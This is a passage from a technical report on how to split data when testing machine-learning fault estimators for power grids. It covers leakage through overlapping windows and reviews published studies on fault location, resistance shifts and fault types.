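| Withheld as a whole | What training and test still share | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Window | The same events, often most of the same samples | That the model can fit these events; nothing about new ones |
| Event | Lines, fault locations, ranges of load and resistance | New faults from the same ranges as the training faults |
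| Fault location | The line and its other faults | Faults at new points on lines that have training faults |
| Line | The network, its instruments, the other lines | Faults on a line of this network that has no training faults |
| Network configuration | The equipment, and possibly the lines and fault locations | The same network after switching of the kind tested |
| Whole grid | Possibly the simulator and its assumptions | Another grid that resembles the ones tested |

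Withholding a line also withholds every location and event on it, so each split from window to line includes the one before it. A split by network configuration does not include the line split, because a fault at the same point on the same line can appear in training with all lines in service and in the test with one line out. A tester whose claim covers new lines in new configurations has to withhold lines and configurations together.

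Testing an estimator on new faults recorded by familiar relays does not show how it will perform on familiar faults recorded by new relays, or vice versa.

Event-level splits are also less certain to keep test events new to the model in simulated data than in field data. Simulations often step through a few fixed settings, so the training set may contain a fault at the same bus as a withheld one, under a slightly different load. If the two faults are nearly identical, the test becomes more like a window split.

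### The order of work

1. Label every record with its event, fault location, line, network configuration and grid, then remove duplicates. In 17 of the 128 datasets that *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* examines, the test set contains exact copies of training series. In one of them, PowerCons, this is true of 67 of the 180 test series.
2. Assign whole groups to training, validation and test. In *EvEMTBench*, Oelhaf and colleagues divide simulated events 70/15/15, with each type of event represented in proportion, and publish the lists so that others can use the same division.
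3. Cut the windows afterwards, separately within each group.
4. Compute scaling factors, fill-in values for missing data and selected features from the training set alone, and apply them unchanged to the rest.
5. Choose the model, its settings and its alarm threshold on the validation set.
6. Score the final model on the test set once.

The order of the second and third steps matters a great deal. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) tried several orders in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, using vibration data from a bearing that ran until it failed. Accuracy was 99.9% when they cut overlapping windows first and shuffled them, but 30%, no better than guessing among three classes, when they divided the recording into 44 blocks and cut windows inside each block. Shuffling single rows before cutting windows also fails, because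 it scrambles the time order and leaves the model nothing to learn. All 44 blocks came from one run, so even the block split doesn't test whether the model works on another bearing.

The last step guards against the leak that occurs when a tester chooses a model by its test score. If 20 candidate models each locate 90% of faults within tolerance and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 95% on the same 100 test events by luck. Reporting that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about five points, even though no test event entered the training data.

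Training on earlier recordings from a real grid and testing on later ones is useful because the estimator will face future data in service, but it doesn't replace grouping. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, lists leaks that can remain after a split by time, including windows that straddle the boundary and scaling factors computed on all the data. The way the recordings were made can also cause problems. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), each class of event comes from its own recording session, and the two most important inputs are the number and total length of network packets. Both may reflect the traffic on the day of recording rather than the attack. Every time-ordered split stays within those sessions, so none can show which explanation is correct.

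### Counting the events behind 76,875 windows

Karabulut, Manna and Develder (2025), in *Generalization of Graph Neural Network Models for Distribution Grid Fault Detection*, trained neural networks to decide whether a window of measurements contains a fault. They simulated short circuits from one phase to ground on the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a distribution network. The simulations included 25 fault locations, three load levels and PMUs at 25 buses. The simulated PMUs deliver 1,000 measurements a second, compared with about 30 for a typical real PMU.

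Each recording lasts 60 milliseconds, with the fault in the last 20. A 20-millisecond window slides along it one step at a time, giving 41 windows, of which 21 end before the fault begins and 20 contain at least a millisecond of it. The total is

$$3 \times 25 \times 25 = 1{,}875 \text{ streams}, \qquad 1{,}875 \times 41 = 76{,}875 \text{ windows}.$$

One factor of 25 in the first product is the number of PMUs, which all record the same fault, so there are $3 \times 25 = 75$ separate faults. Karabulut and colleagues also list three fault resistances, of 0.1, 1 and 10 ohms. Crossing these with the loads and locations would give 225 faults, but also 230,625 windows, three times the number they report. They may have varied resistance together with another factor, but this is unclear from their description. In either case, there are at least several hundred windows for each independent fault.

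They describe the split as random, with 52,500 windows for training (about 68%), 13,125 for validation (17%) and 11,250 for testing (15%). None of these counts is a multiple of 41, so the split cannot have kept every stream whole, let alone every fault.

Successive windows share 19 of their 20 steps and nearly always have the same label. Apart from the first and last in a stream, every test window has two such neighbours. If the split assigned windows independently, the chance that at least one neighbour is in the training set is

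$$1 - (1 - 0.68)^2 \approx 0.90 .$$

If we also count windows up to two steps away, which share at least 18 steps, the figure rises to 99%, except for windows near the ends. The test set is in effect a copy of the training set, shifted by a millisecond.

With 11 of the 25 PMUs, every model reached an F1 score close to 1 on this test. The split cannot show whether these scores fairly reflect the models' ability. They may well do so, since Karabulut and colleagues call the task relatively simple and a phase-to-ground fault of 10 ohms or less is usually easy to detect.

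Assigning each fault entirely to one set would be a clear improvement, but it would support only a narrow claim. With 68% of the 75 faults in training, about 90% of test faults would still share a location with a training fault under a different load. A claim about new locations requires withholding whole locations, and there are only 25. Withholding four would leave 12 test faults, far too few to establish a low failure rate.

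### The same models with unseen instruments

Karabulut and colleagues also ran a test that distinguishes the models much better. They trained on the 11 PMUs, then tested with sets of 7, 15, 19 and 25. Each set is contained in the next larger one, so the set of 7 has no new instruments and the set of 25 has 14.

All the models begin with a recurrent network, which processes the measurements from each PMU in time order. Two of them then combine the PMUs' results by a majority vote or by taking the largest values. The others add a graph neural network, which combines each PMU's result with those of its neighbours in the grid. These models differ in how they weight the neighbours.

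| Model | F1 with 7 or 11 PMUs | F1 when PMUs are added |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks only | Close to 1 | 0.4 or less on average |
| Graph convolution (weights fixed by the graph) | Close to 1 | Weakest of the graph models, already poor with 15 PMUs |
| GraphSAGE (learned way of combining neighbours) | Close to 1 | Down to about 0.75 |
| Graph attention, GATv2 (learned weight for each neighbour) | Close to 1 | Falls by about 12% |

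About 49% of the windows contain a fault, so a baseline that always answers "fault" would have a precision of 0.49, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.66. If the reported F1 is for the fault class, the recurrent networks scored well below this baseline when PMUs were added, and GraphSAGE's lowest score was only slightly above it.

Karabulut and colleagues kept the lines and switches the same throughout and changed only the set of measured buses, which also changed the graph that connects them. The abstract describes the result as generalisation across "different topology settings", but in this report's terms it is a test of new instruments in an unchanged network configuration. They leave switching and reconfiguration to later work.

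They also do not state that the faults in this test were absent from training. If some were present, the good scores are too high, because the model may have learned those faults from the original 11 PMUs, which are still among its inputs. The recurrent networks failed even with that possible advantage, so the test is good evidence that they cannot simply take on new PMUs. It shows only that graph attention may be able to. The error bars come from five training runs with different random seeds, so they measure how much training varies, not how the result would change with other faults.

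### How much a leaky split adds to the score

*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) measured the effect directly on a public dataset from a laboratory grid with four relays. The task is to tell cyberattacks from natural events such as faults, and the dataset has 78,368 distinct rows in 15 files. With rows split at random, a tuned ensemble of decision trees had a macro-F1 of 0.905. With whole files withheld, the same kind of model with the same settings scored 0.594, where random guessing scores 0.50, and it labelled most natural events as attacks. Tuning it again for the new split raised its macro-F1 by only 0.009.

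Under the random split, 45.8% of test rows had a near-copy in training, compared with 5% when whole files were withheld. Nearly all 37 scenarios in the dataset appear in every file, so this drop comes from new recordings of familiar scenarios rather than new kinds of event. *Stop Early, Stay Simple* (2026) also withheld whole files of this dataset, for a five-class task, and none of its models exceeded a macro-F1 of 0.45.

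Leakage does not always matter this much. Islam and Shihavuddin also simulated two transmission grids in which no test row had a near-copy in the training data, and withholding whole days lowered the score by only 0.009 on one grid and 0.026 on the other.

In such comparisons, a stricter split changes the training data as well as the test data, so some of the drop could come from training on less varied examples. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, avoided this problem in a study of bearing faults in rotating machines by training a model once and then changing only the test set.

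Their clearest results come from 17 of the 32 bearings in a Paderborn University dataset, each recorded 20 times under each of four operating conditions. Six of the 17 are healthy, and the other 11 developed damage to the inner or outer ring during accelerated wear tests. Vieira and colleagues divided the bearings at random 20 times. Each time, they trained a neural network on the first three quarters of each recording from the training bearings, using 15 of the 20 repetitions and three of the four conditions. This left four kinds of test data. The score is the probability that the model ranks a recording with a given fault above one without it, averaged over fault types, so guessing gives 50%. The columns show three ways of presenting the vibration signal to the network. The envelope spectrum is the frequency content of the signal's changing amplitude, where bearing damage tends to show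 up clearly.

| Test data | Raw signal | Frequency spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of the training recordings | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| New repetitions, same bearings and conditions | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| New operating condition, same bearings | 86.9% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| New bearings | 54.3% | 61.3% | 77.0% |

With raw signals, the same trained networks are almost perfect on bearings they saw in training but almost useless on new ones. No test segment in the first row overlaps a training segment, so near-copies cannot explain the high scores on familiar bearings. The networks learned to recognise individual bearings. Even testing on a withheld operating condition overstates performance on new bearings by 11 to 33 points.

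On new bearings, the envelope spectrum is 23 points better than the raw signal. The leaky tests would give a designer no reason to prefer it, because the three inputs differ by about one point on familiar recordings.

The size of the effect varied between datasets. In a Case Western Reserve University dataset, scores fell from nearly 100% on familiar bearings under new loads to about 64% on new bearings. In a University of Ottawa dataset, the same change lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points. Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 bearing papers published in 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one gave no details. Most of the 18 reported accuracies above 98%.

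Like these bearing data, grid data consist of many windows from a few physical sources, each with its own signature. A bearing's signature depends on its manufacture and wear, while a fault's depends on its position, its resistance, the load at the time and the strength of the generators feeding it. The third row of the table is the closest parallel to a grid test that withholds events but not locations, so that the model is tested on a known location under a new load. The bearing results are a good reason not to treat such a test as evidence of how the model performs at new locations.

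The percentages don't carry over. Simulated lines have no manufacturing quirks, and the small losses on the two simulated grids suggest that the gap can be small without near-copies. A tester can measure the gap using the bearing experiment's method, which is to set aside some windows from the training events, train once on the rest, and score the model on both those windows and the withheld events. The difference between the two scores is roughly how much a leaky split would have raised the score.

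## Withholding fault types and locations

Splitting the data by event makes the test faults new to the model, but they may still closely resemble the training faults, with the same kind of short circuit on the same line and a similar resistance. To support a claim about unfamiliar faults, a tester has to choose which fault properties to change and which to keep the same.

### The factors of a fault scenario

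| Factor | What it changes in the measurements | A withheld set that is really new |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Which phases dip, and whether current returns through the ground | A whole family, such as all two-phase-to-ground faults |
| Location | Where on the grid the voltage dips most | All faults on a line, or within some electrical distance of a bus |
| Resistance | The size of the dip and of the fault current | Values above or below all those in training |
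| Onset angle | The decaying offset in the fault current | A range of angles, plus the same range half a cycle later |
| Duration | How many measurements fall within the fault | Faults shorter or longer than any in training |
| Clearing action | The network that remains afterwards | Faults that end with a line tripping, if training faults cleared by themselves |

The load and the strength of the generators also affect the measurements, but they are operating conditions rather than properties of the fault.

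*Robustness of Spatio-temporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Location* (2026) uses eleven fault labels, many of which differ only in which phases are involved. If a tester withholds phase-B-to-ground faults but keeps phase-A-to-ground and phase-C-to-ground faults in the training data, the seemingly new test faults are training faults with the phases renamed. Withholding all single-phase faults is a much harder test.

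Onset angle has a similar trap. It is the point on the voltage wave at which the fault begins, and it matters because the current in an inductive circuit cannot jump. In a circuit that carried no current beforehand, the fault current is

$$i(t) = \hat{I}\left[\sin(\omega t + \alpha - \varphi) - \sin(\alpha - \varphi)\, e^{-t/\tau}\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the onset angle, $\varphi$ the angle of the circuit's impedance and $\tau$ the decay time of the offset. Adding 180° to $\alpha$ reverses the sign of the whole waveform and changes nothing else. A tester who withholds angles from 60° to 90° should therefore also withhold those from 240° to 270°. Onset angle matters most for models that use raw waveforms, because the phasor calculation in a PMU removes much of the offset.

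Published simulations end faults in different ways. Karabulut and colleagues simulate faults of 20 milliseconds, and Falas and colleagues simulate faults that clear by themselves after half a second. In Afonin and Chertkov's data, the faulted line never returns to service. PROTECT-90 removes the fault and leaves the line connected. Oelhaf and colleagues show this with a 230-millisecond example. A model trained on PROTECT-90 therefore has no examples of a line tripping in response to a fault, even though breakers clear most faults on real transmission lines this way.

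### One training set and several tests

The table gives a plan for testing a fault locator on a network with ten lines. The training set has faults on lines 1 to 8 with resistances from 0.1 to 10 ohms. It includes every fault type except two-phase-to-ground, but no three-phase faults on line 8.

| Test | Type | Location | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | As in training | Lines 1–8 | 0.1–10 Ω |
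| New type | Two-phase-to-ground | Lines 1–8 | 0.1–10 Ω |
| New location | As in training | Lines 9–10 | 0.1–10 Ω |
| New pair | Three-phase | Line 8 | 0.1–10 Ω |
| Beyond the range | As in training | Lines 1–8 | 10–50 Ω |
| All new | Two-phase-to-ground | Lines 9–10 | 10–50 Ω |

All six tests use the same trained model, so differences between their scores come from the test faults, not the training data. The control contains new events with familiar properties and is the baseline for the other scores. In the "new pair" test, the model has trained on three-phase faults and on faults on line 8, but never on a three-phase fault on line 8.

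The last row is necessary because factors can interact. Suppose the average error is 1 kilometre in the control, 2 kilometres when only the fault type or only the location is new, and 12 kilometres when everything is new. Tests that changed one factor at a time would miss the large error. Testing every combination is usually impractical, since ten fault types, ten lines, five resistances, four onset angles, three durations and two clearing actions give 12,000 combinations at a single load level.

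Withholding values from the middle of a range is a weaker test than using values outside it. If training includes fault resistances of 4 and 6 ohms, a 5-ohm fault has close neighbours on both sides. Tests up to 50 ohms support claims about that range but provide little evidence about a 300-ohm fault through a tree.

A random split does not test an estimator on unseen fault types or locations. *Intelligent Time-Adaptive Transient Stability Assessment System* (2016) places faults at buses and at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each line, repeats them at each load level, and divides the cases at random in a ratio of 3:1. With several load levels, nearly every test fault shares its location with some training faults. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) combines operating cases, faults and clearing durations to build its events, then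 withholds whole operating cases. Its median accuracy of 0.929 in predicting instability on a 118-bus grid is therefore evidence about new operating cases, not about new faults or durations.

A model that chooses its answer from a fixed list needs a different test when one of those answers is withheld from training. Afonin and Chertkov's networks choose among 87 lines, so if training contains no faults on line 40, the network has no examples of when "line 40" is the right answer. A model that chooses among fault types has the same problem with a withheld type. The tester can instead score whether the model declines to answer, or redesign its outputs. For example, a classifier with four yes-or-no outputs, for phases A, B, C and ground, can describe a two-phase-to-ground fault without having trained on one.

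### Measuring how far away a new location is

Bus numbers are only labels, so the difference between two bus numbers says nothing reliable about how similar faults there will look. Circuit laws give a better measure. Let $Y$ be the admittance matrix, which converts the voltages at all buses into the currents injected there. If $Y$ includes the internal admittances of the generators, it has an inverse $Z = Y^{-1}$. A balanced fault at bus $f$ through a resistance $R$ then changes the voltage at bus $b$ by

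$$\Delta V_b = -\frac{Z_{bf}}{Z_{ff} + R}\, V_f^{0},$$

where $V_f^0$ is the voltage at bus $f$ before the fault. The pattern of dips across the grid is column $f$ of $Z$, scaled by a common factor. Two fault locations with nearly the same column produce nearly the same measurements.

The electrical distance between buses $i$ and $j$ summarises how much their columns differ:

$$d_{ij} = \left| Z_{ii} + Z_{jj} - 2 Z_{ij} \right| .$$

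This is the impedance between the two buses, counting all parallel paths. The next table gives distances from bus 2 in the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small test grid. The calculation uses only the standard line and transformer reactances and leaves out generators, loads and resistance.

| Bus | Difference from 2 in bus number | Electrical distance from bus 2 (p.u.) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.11 |
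| 5 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.35 |

Bus 3 comes next in the numbering but is almost twice as far away as bus 5, and bus 8 is farther than bus 12. A tester should report the distance from each withheld location to the nearest training location, and plot the error against that distance. Meghdadi, Tack and colleagues (2021) use a related idea to choose training data in *Versatile and Robust Transient Stability Assessment via Instance Transfer Learning*, where they define a "Fault-Affected Area" based on how a disturbance spreads from the fault.

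Distance also helps identify withheld lines that are not really new. In PROTECT-90, withholding one line of a parallel pair leaves the training set with faults on the other line, which connects the same two buses.

### What the physics term in Falas and others does

The physics-informed network of Falas and colleagues is a useful case to study closely, because they test it on faults at withheld locations. It estimates the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus from the active and reactive power injected at every bus. Training minimises the loss

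$$L = \lambda_d\, d + \lambda_p\, p + \lambda_c\, c, \qquad \lambda_d + \lambda_p + \lambda_c = 1,$$

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|V_{\text{est},i} - V_{\text{true},i}\right|^2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|I_{\text{est},i} - I_{\text{true},i}\right|^2,$$

with $I_{\text{est}} = Y V_{\text{est}}$ and $I_{\text{true}} = Y V_{\text{true}}$. Here $n$ is the number of buses. The term $c$ penalises errors in quantities that should stay constant, such as the voltage at a bus where a generator regulates it. Falas and colleagues assume that nothing stays constant during transients.

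The term $p$ looks like a test of circuit laws, but it compares two currents calculated with the same matrix. Write $e = V_{\text{est}} - V_{\text{true}}$ for the voltage error. Then $I_{\text{est}} - I_{\text{true}} = Y e$, and

$$\lambda_d\, d + \lambda_p\, p = \frac{1}{n}\, e^{*}\left(\lambda_d\, \mathbf{1} + \lambda_p\, Y^{*}Y\right) e,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. Both terms measure the same voltage error, and the physics term only changes how much each pattern of error counts.

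For two buses joined by a line with a reactance of 0.1 p.u., $d$ is 0.0001 and $p$ is zero if both voltage estimates are 0.01 p.u. too high. If one is 0.01 p.u. too high and the other 0.01 p.u. too low, $d$ is still 0.0001, but each current is wrong by 0.2 p.u. and $p$ is 0.04. The physics term penalises errors in the voltage differences between neighbouring buses, which drive the power flows, but does not penalise an error that all buses share. This weighting may well be helpful, since it brings knowledge of the grid into training and could improve a neural network that cannot fit every voltage exactly.

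It is not a check of the estimate against the measurements, though. In their general description of physics-informed training, Falas and colleagues penalise violations of a law $G(V_{\text{est}}, z) = 0$ that links the output to the input. For a state estimator, the natural choice is

$$G(V_{\text{est}}, z) = z - h(V_{\text{est}}),$$

the same residual that weighted least squares uses. It needs no true voltages, so an operator could also compute it in service and treat a large value as a warning. The term $p$ needs $V_{\text{true}}$, which is available only in simulation. Once training ends, nothing in the method checks whether an estimate fits the readings.

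The matrix $Y$ is also the same for every fault, so it omits the admittance that a fault adds at the faulted bus (2 p.u. for a fault resistance of 0.5 p.u.). The loss still has its minimum at the correct voltages, because the omission affects both currents equally, but $p$ contains no information about how a fault at another bus would change the network.

The inputs may contain more information than real meters would provide. Falas and colleagues calculate the injected powers from the bus voltages and the admittance matrix. If they also did this during faults, the power drawn by the fault appears as a negative injection at the faulted bus. At normal voltage, a 0.5 p.u. fault draws 2 p.u., or 200 megawatts on the usual base. Meters on generators and customer loads would not record that power, so the simulated inputs could reveal the fault's location much more clearly than field data.

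### The results on new faults and new imbalances

All the percentages in the table compare the physics-informed network's mean absolute error with that of a plain neural network trained on $d$ alone.

| Grid | Training data | Test data | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | Daily load profile | Other samples from the same profile | Up to 57.3% |
| 14-bus | Shutdown of the generator at bus 2 | Load rises by 40 MW | 23.5% |
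| 14-bus | Same shutdown | Load rises by 80 MW | 8% |
| 14-bus | Generation at bus 2 rises by 40 MW | Load falls by 40 MW | 65.2% |
| 14-bus | Same rise | Load falls by 80 MW | 33.2% |
| 14-bus | Three-phase fault at bus 2 | Same fault at buses 5, 7 and 12 | 20.5% on average |
| 118-bus | Daily load profile | Other samples from the same profile | 82.9% |
| 118-bus | Shutdown of a 314 MW generator at bus 26 | Load rises by 314 MW | 27.7% |
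| 118-bus | Three-phase fault at bus 19 | Same fault at bus 33 | 37.7% |

The fault tests withheld the location and nothing else. Training and test faults were all three-phase, lasted half a second and cleared by themselves. Their resistance was also the same, 0.5 p.u. on the small grid and 0.25 p.u. on the large one. (The caption of the figure for the 14-bus faults mentions different resistances and five scenarios, but the text and the list of scenarios have only three, all at 0.5 p.u.)

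Each model also trained on faults at only one bus, so it had no examples of how the voltage pattern changes with fault location and was unlikely to learn this. Falas and colleagues report that accuracy falls as the test fault gets farther from the training location. The electrical distances to buses 5, 7 and 12 (0.06, 0.20 and 0.35 p.u.) are consistent with this, but buses 7 and 12 also lie beyond transformers, at other voltage levels. Three locations are too few to separate the effect of distance from that of the transformers and voltage levels, and far too few to estimate a failure rate.

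Buses 19 and 33 on the 118-bus grid are only two lines apart in the standard network, although their numbers are far apart. The electrical distance between them is less than 0.12 p.u., about the same as between buses 2 and 3 on the small grid, so the 37.7% result is for a nearby fault location.

These faults may also be mild. In the earlier one-circuit example, a resistance of 0.5 p.u. lowered the voltage by only 2%. An estimator that repeated the pre-fault voltages might do well on such a test, but the study does not include that baseline. It also omits weighted least squares, although the injections at all buses are enough to determine the state.

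In the generator tests, the training and test events push the grid's power balance in the same direction. Losing a generator and adding load both leave the grid short of power, while raising generation and removing load both leave a surplus. When the test imbalance is the same size as in training, the physics-informed network has 23.5% less error than the plain one in the first case and 65% less in the second. When the imbalance is twice as large, and so outside the training range, these advantages fall to 8% and 33%.

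The abstract claims about 65% better performance on "entirely new, unrelated datasets". That figure matches the test in which load falls by 40 megawatts, after training on a 40-megawatt rise in generation. Both events create a 40-megawatt surplus on the same grid, measured with the same instruments. The paper says that its test scenarios "maintain similar system dynamics". "New events on the same grid" would be an accurate description. The 65% is also the best result for a new fault or imbalance, and the next best is 37.7%.

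### Which data chose the network

Falas and colleagues try weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 66 combinations of $\lambda_d$, $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_c$. For each combination, an automatic search trains ten networks that differ in the number of layers, the number of neurons and other settings. Their algorithm keeps the network with the lowest "testing" error. They describe no separate validation set.

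It is unclear whether "testing" data here means a random part of the training dataset or the scenarios listed under "Testing Dataset", which for the fault scenarios are exactly the faults at buses 5, 7 and 12. In the first case, those faults did not influence the choice of network, but in the second, the algorithm used them, so they were not held out. The daily load profiles don't have this ambiguity, because their only test data is a subset of the training dataset. The 57% and 83% reductions are probably for networks chosen using the same errors that the paper reports.

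The search also favours the physics-informed network. Falas and colleagues say that they tuned both kinds of network identically, but the plain network corresponds to one combination of weights, while the physics-informed network can be the best of many. In the fault scenarios, which have no constants to include, up to ten combinations contain the physics term, so the best physics-informed network could come from up to 100 trained networks and the best plain one from only ten. If the physics term had no effect and errors varied between networks with a standard deviation of 10% of the average, the expected error would be 75% of the average for the best of 100 and 85% for the best of ten. The physics-informed network would then appear about 11% better by luck. If Falas and colleagues selected the networks by their errors on the faults at buses 5, 7 and 12, luck could explain a good part of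 the 20.5% difference.

With the daily load profile on the 14-bus grid, almost every combination of weights that included the physics term and gave some weight to $d$ beat the plain network. That improvement is probably not luck, but circuit laws may not be the cause. A tester could check this by replacing $Y$ in the loss with the matrix of another grid of the same size. If the improvement remained, it would come from reweighting in general. The tester could also remove the bias from the search by giving the plain network as many trials as the physics-informed one and choosing both on a separate validation set.

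### The test with biased readings

Falas and colleagues also simulate an attacker who alters the power readings at one bus. They take networks trained on the daily load profile and run them on 100 consecutive samples. The false readings differ from the true ones by 10% in the first third of the samples, 20% in the second and 30% in the last. On the small grid they alter bus 4, which has the most neighbours, or bus 14, which has the fewest. On the large grid they alter bus 54, which has a load of 113 megawatts, so the largest bias there is 34 megawatts.

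With false readings, the physics-informed network had up to 93% less error than the plain network on the 14-bus grid and up to 76% less on the 118-bus grid. Falas and colleagues conclude that it uses physical laws to filter out the false data. But on the 118-bus grid, it already had 83% less error without any attack (0.0077 compared with 0.0452), which explains its lower error under attack. If both tests used the same pair of networks, the attack multiplied the physics-informed network's error by at least 1.4 times as much as the plain network's. Its advantage grew under attack only on the 14-bus grid.

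Circuit laws could hardly have exposed the false readings, because the 14-bus grid has 28 injection readings and 27 unknown state values, which leaves only one spare measurement. A false reading at one bus therefore fits the circuit equations almost as well as a real change of load there. If the trained network did ignore the false readings, it probably relied on the load patterns in its training data, where a daily profile may make the loads at different buses rise and fall together.

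In that case the network would also ignore a real change at a single bus. A factory that increased its consumption by 30% would produce the same readings as the attack, but the correct answer would be different. Testing both cases would show whether the network can distinguish them or has only learned to discount unusual loads.

### A location test with more training faults

Bhattacharva and Bagchi (2026), in *Learned Graph Bases for Neural Operators on Power-System Transients*, withheld from training all faults on some lines of a 48-generator model of the north-eastern US grid. Their neural networks predict the generators' angles, frequencies and voltages over the 4.5 seconds after a three-phase fault. The inputs are all the generators' states in a short window just after the fault, plus labels for the fault's type and line. This is forecasting rather than estimation, but the same test design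 can be applied to estimators.

Withholding all faults on four lines from training made almost no difference to the five networks' accuracy. Their average relative errors were between 0.046 and 0.051 on 200 faults on those lines, compared with 0.043 to 0.053 under normal loading with a random split, in which the test lines also appeared in training. A likely reason is that the input already contains every generator's response to the fault, so the network doesn't have to infer it from the fault's location.

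Under normal loading, errors on a second set of withheld lines were between 0.088 and 0.095, nearly twice as high as on the first set. Training for that test also excluded every heavily loaded case, so either change could be responsible. With so few lines withheld at a time, the result may depend heavily on which lines they are. Repeating the test with several sets of withheld lines, as in cross-validation, would show how much the errors vary with that choice.

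### The fault-resistance shift test

In the PROTECT-90 case study, Oelhaf and colleagues trained models on the lower 80% of the fault-resistance range and tested them on the upper 20%, then trained on the upper 80% and tested on the lower 20%. If the resistances are spread evenly between 0.1 and 10 ohms, the test faults were above about 8 ohms in the first test and below about 2 ohms in the second. All windows were 20 milliseconds long.

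| Task and model | Ordinary five-fold test | Tested on high resistances | Tested on low resistances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault type, MLP (macro-F1) | 0.991 | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| Fault type, boosted trees (macro-F1) | 0.745 | 0.731 | 0.725 |
| Location, MLP (MAE, % of line length) | 10.20 | 10.33 | 12.34 |
| Location, boosted trees (MAE, % of line length) | 14.78 | 16.79 | 14.30 |

The largest change is a 21% increase in the MLP's location error on low resistances. The boosted trees did worse on high resistances instead, but their results come from one training run, compared with five for the MLP. Oelhaf and colleagues note that the ordinary test is not an exact control because they did not match training set sizes.

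These small changes provide limited reassurance because the shift in fault resistance was also small in electrical terms. The short-circuit powers of the external grids in PROTECT-90 correspond to internal impedances of about 8 to 90 ohms. If the total reactance between the source and the fault is 20 ohms, and other resistance is ignored, raising the fault resistance from 8 to 10 ohms lowers the fault current by 4%, while raising it from 10 to 100 ohms lowers it by 78%. The test therefore supports a claim about resistances close to the training range, but not about faults through trees or dry soil, which can have much higher resistance.

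The same circuit may explain why low resistances were harder for the MLP. If the lines and source add 2 ohms of resistance, the offset in the fault current decays in about 5 milliseconds for a 10-ohm fault, 6 milliseconds for an 8-ohm fault, 16 milliseconds for a 2-ohm fault and 30 milliseconds for a 0.1-ohm fault. Within a 20-millisecond window, faults below 2 ohms would therefore have waveforms quite unlike those in training. This is only a possible explanation, and it does not fit the boosted trees' results.

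Resistance alone is a poor measure of severity, since 10 ohms matters much more near a strong source than near a weak one. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026), which also uses PROTECT-90, measures severity by the largest phase current at any relay in the first full cycle after the fault begins. Withholding the faults with the smallest currents would test more directly whether a model can handle faults that are hard to detect.

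A shifted test can even be easier than the ordinary one. *EvEMTBench*, by Oelhaf and colleagues, reports that the location error on the double-line grid fell from 16.1% of line length on ordinary test faults to 5.2% on the shifted set. The shifted set has a single operating point and only five fault positions, so it lacks much of the variation that makes faults hard to locate. The paper warns against reading the lower error as robustness. Running a conventional baseline on both sets would show whether the shifted faults are easier in general.

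### Tests on unseen fault types

Tests that withhold a whole type of short circuit seem to be rare. Karabulut and colleagues use only single-phase-to-ground faults, and Falas and colleagues, like Bhattacharva and Bagchi, use only three-phase faults. Oelhaf and colleagues include all ten types in their case study but leave shifts between fault families to later work. Results for one type may not apply to another. This matters most for studies of three-phase faults, because single-phase-to-ground faults make up about 75 to 80% of all faults, according to Karabulut and colleagues.

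Circuit theory shows what is missing from three-phase training data. Engineers describe an unbalanced grid by three impedances: positive-sequence $Z_1$, negative-sequence $Z_2$ and zero-sequence $Z_0$. The last of these applies to current that flows equally in all three phases and returns through the ground. With a voltage $V$ before the fault and a fault resistance $R$, the fault currents are

$$I_{\text{three-phase}} = \frac{V}{Z_1 + R}, \qquad I_{\text{single-phase}} = \frac{3V}{Z_1 + Z_2 + Z_0 + 3R} .$$

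Two grids can have the same $Z_1 = Z_2 = j0.1$ p.u. but different $Z_0$, say $j0.3$ p.u. in the first and $j0.05$ p.u. in the second. With no fault resistance, a three-phase fault draws 10 p.u. in both grids, while a single-phase fault draws 6 p.u. in the first and 12 p.u. in the second. Data from three-phase faults are identical for the two grids, so no model could learn the difference from them, however large the training set. Training on single-phase faults and testing on three-phase faults is a fairer test, because measurements during a single-phase fault depend on all three impedances.

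Zero-sequence impedance depends on how a network's transformers are grounded, and so do the measurements that distinguish some fault types. *A Hybrid Two-Stage Machine Learning Pipeline for Fault Detection and Classification* (2026) uses zero-sequence measurements to help separate three-phase faults with and without ground. On one of two datasets, this raised the F1 score for the pair from 0.39 to 0.997. But the relationship between the zero-sequence signal and the fault type was reversed between the two networks, so a fixed threshold set on one would fail on the other. A model trained to recognise a fault type on one network may therefore need retraining on another.

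PROTECT-90 would suit a test on unseen fault types, because its 9,022 faults are divided about equally among four families. A tester could train a locator on three families, test it on the roughly 2,250 faults in the fourth, and repeat this for each family. The tester should report each family's result separately, since the example above suggests that some families will be much harder than others.

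In studies of stability, which predict whether generators will stay synchronised after a disturbance, an "unseen fault" can instead mean an event that removes more components from the grid. *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) compares models' errors on events that remove two or three components with their errors on events that remove only one. For two of the older neural networks, the errors rose by factors of about 13 and 30. The paper's own model, a transformer pre-trained on other data, kept nearly the same error on unstable cases. This is a demanding test of how models handle more severe events, and it also changes which parts of the grid remain in service. It does not show how any of the models would handle a kind of short circuit absent from training.

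## Withholding operating points, network configurations and whole grids

An estimator also has to keep working as loads rise and fall, generators start and stop, and operators switch lines. Some of these changes only give the estimator unfamiliar inputs, while others change the correct estimate for the same inputs.

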